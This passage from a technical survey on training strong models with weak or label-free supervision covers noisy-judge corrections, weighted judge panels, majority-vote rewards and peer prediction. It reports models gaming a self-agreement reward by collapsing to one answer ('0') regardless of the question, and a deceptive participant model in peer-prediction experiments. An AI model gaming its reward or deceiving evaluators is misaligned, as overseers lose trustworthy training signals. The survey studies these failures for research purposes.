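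1. The untrained strong model compares the two responses, A and B, under several prompts and in both orders. Its average preference becomes the prior, the probability that A is better before anyone looks at the weak label.
2. A simple statistical model estimates how reliable the weak label is for each pair. It uses the weak model's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree. The fit makes the observed weak labels as probable as possible and uses no ground truth.
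3. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the weak label to give a new probability that A is better.
4. The method softens the uncertain probabilities, and the strong model trains on the results.
5. The trained model's predictions help to re-estimate the weak model's reliability and update the labels. The method goes through this loop twice.

For example, suppose the strong model gives A a 20% chance of being better, but the weak model prefers A. For pairs like this one, the weak model chooses A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The updated probability is

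$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.14}{0.46} \approx 0.30.$$

The weak label raises the probability from 20% to 30%, but the training target still favours B. If the weak model's rates were 95% and 5%, the probability would rise to 83%, and the target would favour the weak label over the strong model's prediction.

### Keeping labels that fit the strong model's representations

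Another of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.75 by selecting labels instead of changing them. The agents called it Overlap Density, like the measure of Shin and colleagues, but it doesn't look for easy and hard patterns directly. It takes the strong model's internal representation of each example before training and computes four scores:

1. how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the weak label from the representation
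2. how many of the example's nearest neighbours have the same weak label
3. how close those neighbours are, which shows whether the example is typical or isolated
4. how near the weak model's confidence is to about 89%, since very high confidence may come from a shortcut and low confidence from noise.

The method puts the scores on a common scale, adds them with different weights and keeps the best half of the examples, with equal numbers for each answer. The strong model then trains on the weak labels of that half.

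It is unclear how much the representations contributed. A simpler method from the same project reached 0.68 without the strong model's representations, by training first on the half of the data with the most confident weak labels and then on all the data. Yet the human-tuned baselines, one of which also trained on confident weak labels, reached at most 0.23. Because the agents could make unlimited submissions, a difference such as 0.75 against 0.68 is weak evidence that one method is better.

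### Correcting a noisy reward

In reinforcement learning, a trainer who knows a judge's average error rates can correct its rewards without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. The first replaces the verdict $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ 1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.14. Right answers average a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, exactly as with a perfect judge. But dividing by a small J greatly magnifies random variation.

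The second correction needs only the false negative rate, here 20%. It multiplies the gradient by 0.2 for an accepted answer and by −0.8 for a rejected one. For right answers, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. For wrong answers, it is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for right ones.

Cai and colleagues use a weak model to estimate the false negative rate during training. A rule-based program checks every answer, and TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rechecks a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the program accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and TinyV rechecks 70 of the rejected answers and finds 6 of them right. That suggests 60 wrongly rejected answers in total. If all the accepted answers are right, the false negative rate is 60/360, or about 17%. TinyV's own errors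 can distort this estimate. If 3 of the 6 answers it marked right were actually wrong, the true rate would be about 9%.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Strong model | Before training | Rules alone | Language-model judge alone | Rules, with rejections overturned | Rules, with corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
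| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Using the small checker only to estimate an error rate worked better than letting it overturn individual verdicts, but improved on rules alone by a modest 1.4 to 2.4 points.

The known error rates may not have produced this result. Both corrections only shift or rescale the reward, and GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels any such change. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out this normalisation when they apply a correction, so their comparison with ordinary GRPO changes both the reward and the normalisation. For instance, if the program rejects all the answers in a group, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them, but the second correction makes them all less probable.

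One of their tests strengthens this doubt. They made the judge wrongly reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the second correction raised it to 31.9%. A single average error rate doesn't identify the formats in which the judge rejects more correct answers, so the change in normalisation probably explains much of the difference.

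### Weighting many judges

Unweighted panels of judges brought little or no improvement in Laddha and colleagues' experiments. A panel can do better if more accurate judges get more weight, and researchers can sometimes estimate each judge's accuracy with very little ground truth. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, called Weaver.

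The idea is that accurate judges tend to agree with one another. Suppose that half of the answers are right and that each judge errs equally often on right and wrong ones, independently of the other judges. If $a_i$ is judge $i$'s accuracy and $m_i = 2a_i - 1$, then for any two judges

$$2 \times \text{agreement rate} - 1 = m_i\,m_j.$$

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the answers, 1 and 3 on 62%, and 2 and 3 on 59%, the three products are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18. Then $m_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.24 / 0.18 = 0.64$, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 65% for judge 3.

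Bayes' rule then combines their verdicts. If judges 2 and 3 accept an answer and judge 1 rejects it, the odds that it is right are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.65}{0.35} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.83,$$

or a probability of about 45%. A simple majority would accept the answer, but the weighted panel narrowly rejects it.

Weaver applies a more general version of this calculation to 33 reward models and prompted judges. It first turns their scores into yes-or-no verdicts and removes the least useful judges. It also needs ground truth for about 1% of the questions, partly to estimate how often answers are right overall.

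Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four science, mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks. Its first answer was correct 68.4% of the time on average, and majority voting among its answers reached 72.2%. A simple average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%, while Weaver reached 87.7%. Always picking a correct answer when one existed would have scored 91.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B and judges of at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver scored 70.0% and majority voting 57.2%.

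These judges were weak mainly in accuracy, since many were about as large as the model they judged. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also fitted separate weights for easier and harder questions, which they grouped by the share of answers that were right. This grouping requires more ground truth than the 1% sample provides, so their results may be somewhat optimistic. A 400-million-parameter model, which is weak in size too, was trained on Weaver's combined scores and kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. The researchers used Weaver only to choose among finished answers. They suggest using its verdicts as training labels but did not test this.

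The calculation also depends on the judges' errors being independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose judges 2 and 3 make some of the same mistakes and agree on 74% of the answers instead of 59%, while their true accuracies stay the same. The formula now gives an accuracy of 99% for judge 2 and only 74% for judge 1, which is actually the best of the three.

### When the strong model is wrong

Methods that check weak labels against the strong model's own predictions have a similar weakness, because they tend to confirm the strong model's errors. Suppose the strong model is wrongly almost certain that B is better and gives A a 2% chance. The weak model correctly chooses A, with rates of 95% and 5%. Bayes' rule gives

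$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28,$$

so the strong model trains on a target that favours its own mistake. In practice the result could be worse, because the method learns the weak model's reliability without ground truth. If the two models often disagree on some kind of question, it may conclude that the weak model is unreliable there and discount its labels further.

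Selecting labels by representation has the same problem. If the strong model represents ironic and sincere praise similarly, a correct "negative" label on an ironic review differs from its neighbours' labels, and the filter tends to remove it. Relying on the strong model's untrained predictions is also why one of the agents' methods failed on code.

Weak labels are most valuable where the weak model is right and the strong model is wrong. A method that relies on the strong model to judge labels can't distinguish these from the weak model's mistakes. A trainer who can get only a few clean labels could reasonably collect them for a sample of the examples where the two models disagree, to find out which model is right more often.

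## Agreement between answers as a training signal

A trainer without ground truth can reward agreement between answers. The agreement can be among the strong model's samples, between the strong model and the weak one, or among the weak model's samples. When only the strong model's samples are compared, the weak model at most checks whether they match, but in the other two cases it has to attempt the questions itself. All three methods assume that separate attempts agree more often on the correct answer than on the same mistake.

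### When a majority beats a single sample

Suppose each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong answer to give. The majority of an odd number $k$ of samples is then right with probability

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

| One sample | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
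| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |

When a question has only two possible answers, taking more samples makes the majority vote more reliable if each sample has more than a 50% chance of being right, and less reliable if the chance is below 50%. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer only has to be the most common one. For example, if each sample has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 20% chance of giving each of three wrong ones, a vote among three samples is right 45% of the time (with ties broken at random), and a vote among very many samples is almost always right.

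You can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. Suppose each question again has only one possible wrong answer, and the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 60% of the time on average. A vote among 25 samples is right on nearly all of the first half and 2% of the second, so voting lowers the average to 51%.

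Rewarding every answer that matches the majority gives the same rewards as ground truth when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, every right answer gets a reward of 0 and some wrong answers get 1, so J is negative on that question, and training on that question alone would make the right answer rarer.

### When two models give the same answer

Agreement between two models can be strong evidence even if one of them is usually wrong. Let the strong model be right with probability $s$ and the weak model with probability $w$, independently, and let $m$ be the chance that two wrong answers coincide. An answer that both models give is right with probability

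$$\frac{s\,w}{s\,w + (1-s)(1-w)\,m}.$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $w = 0.3$, an answer that both models give is correct 93% of the time if their wrong answers coincide 5% of the time, as they might when the answer is a number. On a yes-or-no question, wrong answers always coincide, and the figure falls to 39%, which is lower than the strong model's own accuracy of 60%. Misconceptions that both models share also raise $m$.

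*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used this kind of agreement with models now long out of date. Llama-2-70B and a smaller, weaker model each answered 7,000 grade-school math problems in the style of GSM8K, and the researchers kept the problems where the final answers matched. Depending on the weaker model, 88% to 92% of the kept answers were right. The table shows Llama-2-70B's GSM8K accuracy after one round of fine-tuning on its own solutions.

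| Weak model | Weak model's accuracy | Trained on all solutions | Trained on solutions that match the weak model | Trained on solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 25.2 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.8 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |

Filtering solutions by agreement raised scores by 0.6 to 3.1 points over training on every solution. The filter helped far more when the strong model trained on the weak model's solutions. With Gemma-2B's solutions, it raised the score from 29.0% to 42.9%, still well below what the strong model reached on its own solutions. Each weak model had first trained on 7,000 other problems with correct solutions, so the method did use some ground truth.

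On the harder MATH problems, Llama-2-7B scored 4.4% and the strong model scored 11.4%. When the two models gave the same answer, it was right 46% of the time. This is much higher than either model's accuracy alone, but more than half of the training data were still wrong.

Yang and colleagues then used the strong model's majority vote to build preference pairs. If at least 6 of 10 samples gave the same answer, they treated it as correct and compared the weak model's solution with it. In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15, so its solution became the rejected response, and one of the strong model's solutions ending in 25 became the preferred one. DPO on such pairs raised GSM8K scores by 2.6 to 8.5 points. In a test with Llama-2-7B as the weak model, DPO brought no gain when both responses came from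 the strong model. The weak model's mistakes therefore seem to have been useful as examples to avoid. On MATH, where the vote was less reliable, DPO lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

### When the weak model agrees with itself

A weak model's consistency can show which of its answers to trust. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each question ten times. They kept its most frequent answer if that answer's share of the samples reached a threshold, then trained Llama 3 70B on the weak model's solutions. Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate.

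Raising the threshold also removed hard questions more often than easy ones. On MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, the average level fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Above some threshold, the strong model got worse even though its training labels kept getting more accurate.

To recover the hard questions that had been discarded, Shi and colleagues gave them to the trained strong model and kept the answers on which its samples agreed. They then trained a fresh copy of the original strong model on these answers and the consistent weak labels. GSM8K accuracy was 75.2% with unfiltered weak labels, 80.3% with consistent ones and 81.5% after the second step. On MATH, the second step raised accuracy from 34.0% to 35.2%.

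These are the best results over several thresholds, and the corresponding PGRs of about 120% are less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, only 5.6 points separated the weak model from the strong model trained on ground truth, so each extra point adds 18 percentage points to the PGR. The weak model had also been tuned to follow instructions and the strong one hadn't, so the strong model may have learned mainly how to lay out a solution.

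Most of the benefit came from the weak model's consistency. This consistency can provide evidence that the strong model lacks, but mostly on questions that are easy for the weak model. On the hard questions, the second step relied on agreement among the strong model's own answers.

### What an agreement checker has to do

Votes are easy to count when every answer is a number, but counting answers written in words requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. "The early Polish state" and "Poland" share no words but can be the same answer to a question about who once ruled Silesia. To match them, a model has to understand the phrases but doesn't need to know any history.

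In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used a language model to check whether answers matched known correct ones. In preliminary tests, Qwen3-4B and a model with 235 billion parameters differed in accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, though disagreements in opposite directions could cancel out in that average. The small model was usually stricter and tended to reject correct answers with unexpected wording. Saparina and Lapata used the checker only to grade test answers. For the training reward they counted overlapping words, which was much faster and worked well enough, although it would give "Poland" no credit here. Still, the small gap fits the earlier finding that small judges do very well on mathematics when they only have to compare a final answer with a key.

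A checker's mistakes can change the result of a vote. Suppose the right answer makes up 40% of the samples, half in one wording and half in another, and a single wrong answer makes up 30%. A checker that is too strict splits the right answer into two groups of 20%, and the wrong answer wins. If two different wrong answers make up 30% each, a checker that is too lenient merges them into a false majority of 60%. Some answers also cannot be grouped consistently. "The early Polish state" may match "Poland", and "Poland" may match "modern Poland", but the early Polish state and modern Poland are different states.

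Comparing every pair among 64 samples takes 2,016 comparisons per question, but comparing each sample with one member of each existing group takes far fewer if there are few groups.

### Voting without exact matches

In *semantic voting*, the matching model doesn't even give a verdict. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, applied it to translation and summarisation, where two good answers are almost never identical. Their matching model, SimCSE, is a small sentence-embedding model: it turns a text into a vector $e$, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. SimCSE can neither translate nor summarise. The procedure has four steps:

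1. The strong model writes 64 answers to a prompt.
2. SimCSE embeds them, and a clustering algorithm keeps only the largest group $C$ of similar answers.
3. Each answer $j$ in the group gets a score based on its average similarity to the others,
$$S_j = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\in C,\,k\neq j}\cos(e_j, e_k).$$
4. The most typical answer becomes the preferred response and the least typical one the rejected response in a pair for DPO.

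Jiang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training a model without labels. In self-judging, the model scores its own answers. Entropy minimisation rewards it for answers it gives with high confidence. The table shows BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, averaged over translations into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish.

| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
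|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen, 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

The main advantage of semantic voting is that it rarely makes the model worse. In the full comparison of 66 scores, which covers both tasks and two measures for each, semantic voting improved on the untrained model in 64, while self-judging made 42 scores worse and entropy minimisation made 30 worse. Semantic voting also took at most a few percent of the computing time that the other methods needed to produce their training signals.

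Entropy minimisation beat semantic voting on 21 of the 66 scores, including 11 of the 12 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On news summaries, entropy minimisation raised that model's score for overlap with a reference summary from 7.2 to 20.7, while semantic voting raised it only to 9.2. Some gains from semantic voting were also tiny, such as the largest Llama model's rise from 20.68 to 20.72 on the same summaries.

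A typical answer isn't necessarily a good one. If 60 of 64 summaries of an article about a drug trial leave out a serious side effect, the four that mention it are among the least typical, and one of them may become the rejected response. SimCSE can't detect the omission because it never compares a summary with the article.

The method also needs samples that differ in substance. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) used a similar vote to choose among finished answers, without training. The vote raised the accuracy of three small models on mathematics by 10 to 29 percentage points, but it raised scores on open-ended prompts by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. One model's 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" all opened with the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed.

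For one instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the largest group typically held 97% of the answers to an open-ended prompt, compared with 38% for the version without instruction tuning. Sampling more randomly made the answers more varied but lowered their quality by more than voting raised it. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that embeddings can also group answers that share a template but differ in content. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differ by one word, and a checker that reads both answers should be much better than embeddings at separating them.

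### How a model learns to agree with itself

Majority voting becomes more dangerous when the model votes again at every step of training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* For each question, the model wrote 32 solutions, and every solution with the most common answer earned a reward of 1. At first, the model improved about as fast as it did when rewarded using ground-truth answers. On competition problems it had not trained on, its best score was roughly twice its score before training.

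On DAPO, the hardest of the three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with ground truth kept improving accuracy slowly. On MATH, another of the sets, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes through the data. The voting reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

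This happens because a model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly, so it gets the highest possible reward on every question. Once all its samples agree, their rewards are equal, and the votes provide no signal that could move the model away from that answer.

This can start with hard questions. Suppose the right answer to such a question makes up 4% of the samples, 5% of the samples end in 0 because the model tends to write 0 when it can't solve a problem, and every other answer is rarer. The vote then selects 0. If this happens on many questions, training repeatedly rewards answering 0, and the model begins to do so on questions it could have answered correctly.

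Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, give an example from a model trained by majority vote. The question asks for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is the value of

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac13}}$$

in lowest terms. The model correctly works out that the fraction is 109/33 and that 109 + 33 = 142. It then gives 0 as its final answer. In one of their runs, the accuracy of the majority answers rose briefly and then fell to near zero.

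Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of making the vote less dependent on the answers it rewards. One takes the vote among answers to a reworded version of each question. The other takes it among answers from a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step, the copy's parameters become $\alpha$ times their old values plus $1-\alpha$ times the current model's, with $\alpha$ rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO questions. MATH-500 and AMC are sets of competition problems.

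| Source of the rewards | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Model's own vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Vote on a reworded question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Slow copy's vote | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| Both changes | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
| Ground truth | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

Rewording the questions kept training stable on MATH but did not prevent collapse on DAPO. That makes sense, because a model that always answers 0 agrees with itself however the question is worded. Training on the slow copy's votes stayed stable on both. A model that starts to answer 0 everywhere gains nothing until the copy does the same, and by the end of training each step replaces only a ten-thousandth of the copy. But the copy has to keep learning. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, its votes stayed equally accurate throughout training and the trained models usually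 did worse.

Ground truth still gave the best results on the two sets of competition problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of stopping training when accuracy on a small labelled set starts to fall.

### Whether an outside checker prevents collapse

None of these experiments tests a separate agreement checker, so its likely effect has to be inferred from how the reward works. A strong model rewarded for agreeing with itself may produce answers that match too easily, such as "142 or 0", or long vague statements that a lenient checker treats as equivalent. A checker that stays fixed while the strong model trains, and that requires one definite answer, can reject these false matches. It is also harder to fool than an embedding model, which may rate two texts as similar because they share boilerplate.

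But if all 32 solutions end in the same wrong answer, 0, even a perfect checker will confirm that they match, and the error will be rewarded. Better matching can't fix this, because comparing answers with each other doesn't show whether they are correct.

Preventing collapse requires information from outside the group of matching answers. A trainer can count how often the same answer appears across unrelated questions, which requires no model, or score an answer by how well it predicts other answers. A frozen weak model could also solve the questions itself, and the strong model would earn a reward for agreeing with it. Always answering 0 would then earn a reward only on questions where the weak model answers 0. However, the strong model would do best by predicting the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones.

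### Why wrong votes can still teach

Collapse makes the early success of majority voting harder to explain. On a single question, the vote can only return the answer that the model already prefers, so it shouldn't be able to correct that preference. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of a vote depends on the whole batch, because each training step adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the sum to shared parameters. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote on one question therefore hardly affects the model's answers to that question, and it does harm only if the wrong votes on many questions push the model in the same direction.

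To make this precise, they split the update from majority voting into two parts,

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E,$$

where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that ground truth would give and $E$ is at right angles to it. The number $\beta$ only changes the size of the useful step, while $E$ turns it in another direction. For a batch of $B$ questions, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority,

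$$\frac{\lVert E\rVert^2}{\lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert^2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and the true gradient for one question, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how much the errors and the true gradients, respectively, point the same way across questions.

Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, each error is as large as a true gradient, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors point in unrelated directions, $\rho_e$ is 0, and with 256 questions $E$ is 22% as long as the true update. With 10,000 questions it is 4% as long, because the true gradients add up while the errors mostly cancel. If the errors are as well aligned as the true gradients, $E$ never falls below 30% of the true update's length, however large the batch.

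Wilson and colleagues measured these gradients on mathematics problems for five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. After a correction for the limited number of questions, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the one from ground truth, within the margin of error, for all five models. The votes were often wrong. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the questions. On another 76 questions, it was wrong although some samples were right. Judging by the gradients, the whole batch's update would still make right answers more probable on 82% of those 76.

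They also compared different rewards on the same answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the table, alignment is the corrected cosine between the reward's average update and the true update. An alignment of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative number means the reward's update points away from the true one.

| Reward | Wrong verdicts | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
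| Ground truth, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Ground truth, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Ground truth, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Agreement with the most confident answer | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.42 |

The length rule marks the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. It produces as many wrong verdicts as random flips do, but destroys most of the signal that random flips leave intact. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' experiments on random and systematic errors.

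Training by vote on other questions can correct a wrong majority answer. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong at the start on 66 hard test problems, and after 20 steps of this training it was right on 13 of them. This was nearly three times the rate at which the majority changed from wrong to right between two sets of samples from the same model. Of the 68 majority answers that were right at the start, only 3 became wrong.

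The theory describes single steps, and over a whole run, training on majority votes still did worse than training on ground truth. Before training, a majority vote among 64 samples was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% for the model trained on votes and 84.5% for the model trained on ground truth. Training on votes therefore mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often. The training runs also covered only one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

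The runs lasted just 26 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse after several hundred. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues followed most closely, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The two results may differ because wrong votes early in training vary from question to question and mostly cancel. A habit of answering 0 produces the same error on every question, so a larger batch doesn't average it out. Repeating the same questions could have a similar effect, because the same errors recur on each pass.

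Choosing which model supplies the votes involves a trade-off. After 20 steps, votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as the current model's (33% of questions against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Votes from the current model are more useful at each step, but they can collapse along with the model. The slowly changing copy in *Co-rewarding* is a compromise between the frozen and current models.

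The same reasoning applies to an agreement checker. Its occasional failures to match unusual wordings should largely cancel out across a batch, but the errors would not cancel if it accepted vague answers on every question.

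## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

Majority voting rewards only the most common answer, so a correct answer that few samples reach gets no reward. *Peer prediction* instead rewards an answer for helping to predict the other answers. The idea comes from economics, where researchers wanted to pay people for honest opinions that nobody could check.

### Paying raters without knowing the truth

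*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) is about systems that collect ratings of products and sellers. Paying raters only for agreeing with each other would discourage honest reports of unusual experiences. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so she would earn more by reporting a good one.

Their solution uses each rater's report to calculate how likely another rater, the reference rater, is to give each possible report. The first rater's payment depends on the probability this forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report. The payment follows a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by giving her true probabilities. The system calculates the forecast, so the rater only has to report what she experienced.

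In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product satisfies 85% of raters and a poor one 45%. A rater who was satisfied should expect another rater to be satisfied with probability 71%, and one who was dissatisfied should expect it with probability 54%. If agreement were all that paid, the dissatisfied rater would report "good". With a logarithmic scoring rule, an honest report of "bad" earns her on average

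$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69,$$

while a false report of "good" earns

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75.$$

Honesty pays better, and adding a constant can make all the payments positive.

This works if the other raters are honest. If everyone always reports "good", each rater earns $\ln 0.71 \approx -0.34$, more than the honest raters' average of −0.63. A rater who alone switched to "bad" would earn less. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call such uninformative equilibria a long-standing concern. Miller and colleagues point out that the raters cannot all gain from colluding if they fund one another's payments.

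### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a later version of the idea, by Schoenebeck and Yu, to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the *expert*, then predicts their answers:

1. One participant becomes the *source* and another the *target*.
2. The expert receives the question and the target's answers to three earlier questions. The program records the probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer.
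3. The expert also receives the source's answers to all four questions, and the program records the new probability.
4. The source's score is
$$\log \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target}).$$
5. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up each participant's scores as a source.

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 0.10. A source whose answer raises this to 0.40 scores $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and one whose answer lowers it to 0.08 scores $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$. The target earns nothing in this role, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that respondents don't know which role they will have, so each should answer as if it were the source.

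Subtracting the first term removes the reward for empty agreement. If all raters always report "good" and the expert has learned this, it predicts "good" with certainty before seeing any source, and every score is 0. Honest raters in the example above would average about 0.015. A model that answers 0 to every question, as in the collapse of majority voting, should also get no reward once the expert has learned to expect that answer.

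The expert predicts whole written answers, not just the final choice. One question in the paper is about when a legal rule about evidence does not apply. A deceptive participant's answer cited a "mind-reading specialist", and giving the expert this answer lowered the log-probability it assigned to another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, a score of −16.4. In total, the deceptive participant scored −16.7, while two honest participants scored 34.9 and 33.8, even though they had chosen different options and at most one of them was right.

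These totals include each answer's score for predicting itself, which the published algorithm counts but the proofs leave out. This term is larger for answers the expert considers less likely, whether or not they are informative. Without this term, the scores are −21.4, 19.0 and 9.5. The order stays the same, but the two honest answers are no longer nearly equal.

### What the theorems guarantee

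In the theory, each participant has a private answer, the one it actually believes, and is honest if it reports that answer. The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how likely each combination of private answers is. Under this assumption, when everyone is honest, no participant or expert can expect to gain by changing its behaviour alone, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward.

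The proof uses the fact that, with an ideal expert, the source's average score is the mutual information between the two answers,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(A_s, A_t)}{P(A_s)\,P(A_t)}\right],$$

where $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ the target's. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer or leaving something out can't increase what it reveals, so a participant has nothing to gain from either. The experts receive payments under a logarithmic scoring rule, which makes honest probabilities their best choice too.

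Some dishonest equilibria score as well as honest reporting. If every participant swaps "yes" and "no" and the expert knows this, the answers predict one another as well as before. Even a "strongly truthful" mechanism, as *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) defines it, makes honesty score strictly higher only than strategies that don't relabel answers in this way.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since models trained on different data will have different beliefs. Their second theorem lets the priors vary. It assumes that participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same distribution, and that these priors can differ only by a limited amount. If the pools of participants and experts are large enough, then with high probability nobody can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by being dishonest. Halving $\varepsilon$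 requires pools roughly four times as large.

Neither theorem is likely to cover a tiny expert predicting the answers of much larger models. The first requires the expert to reason perfectly from the shared prior, and the second requires it to come from the same population as the participants. In slides for a talk on the work, Qiu and colleagues list dropping the assumptions of a shared prior and ideal reasoning as a question for future research.

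### Why the expert need not know the answer

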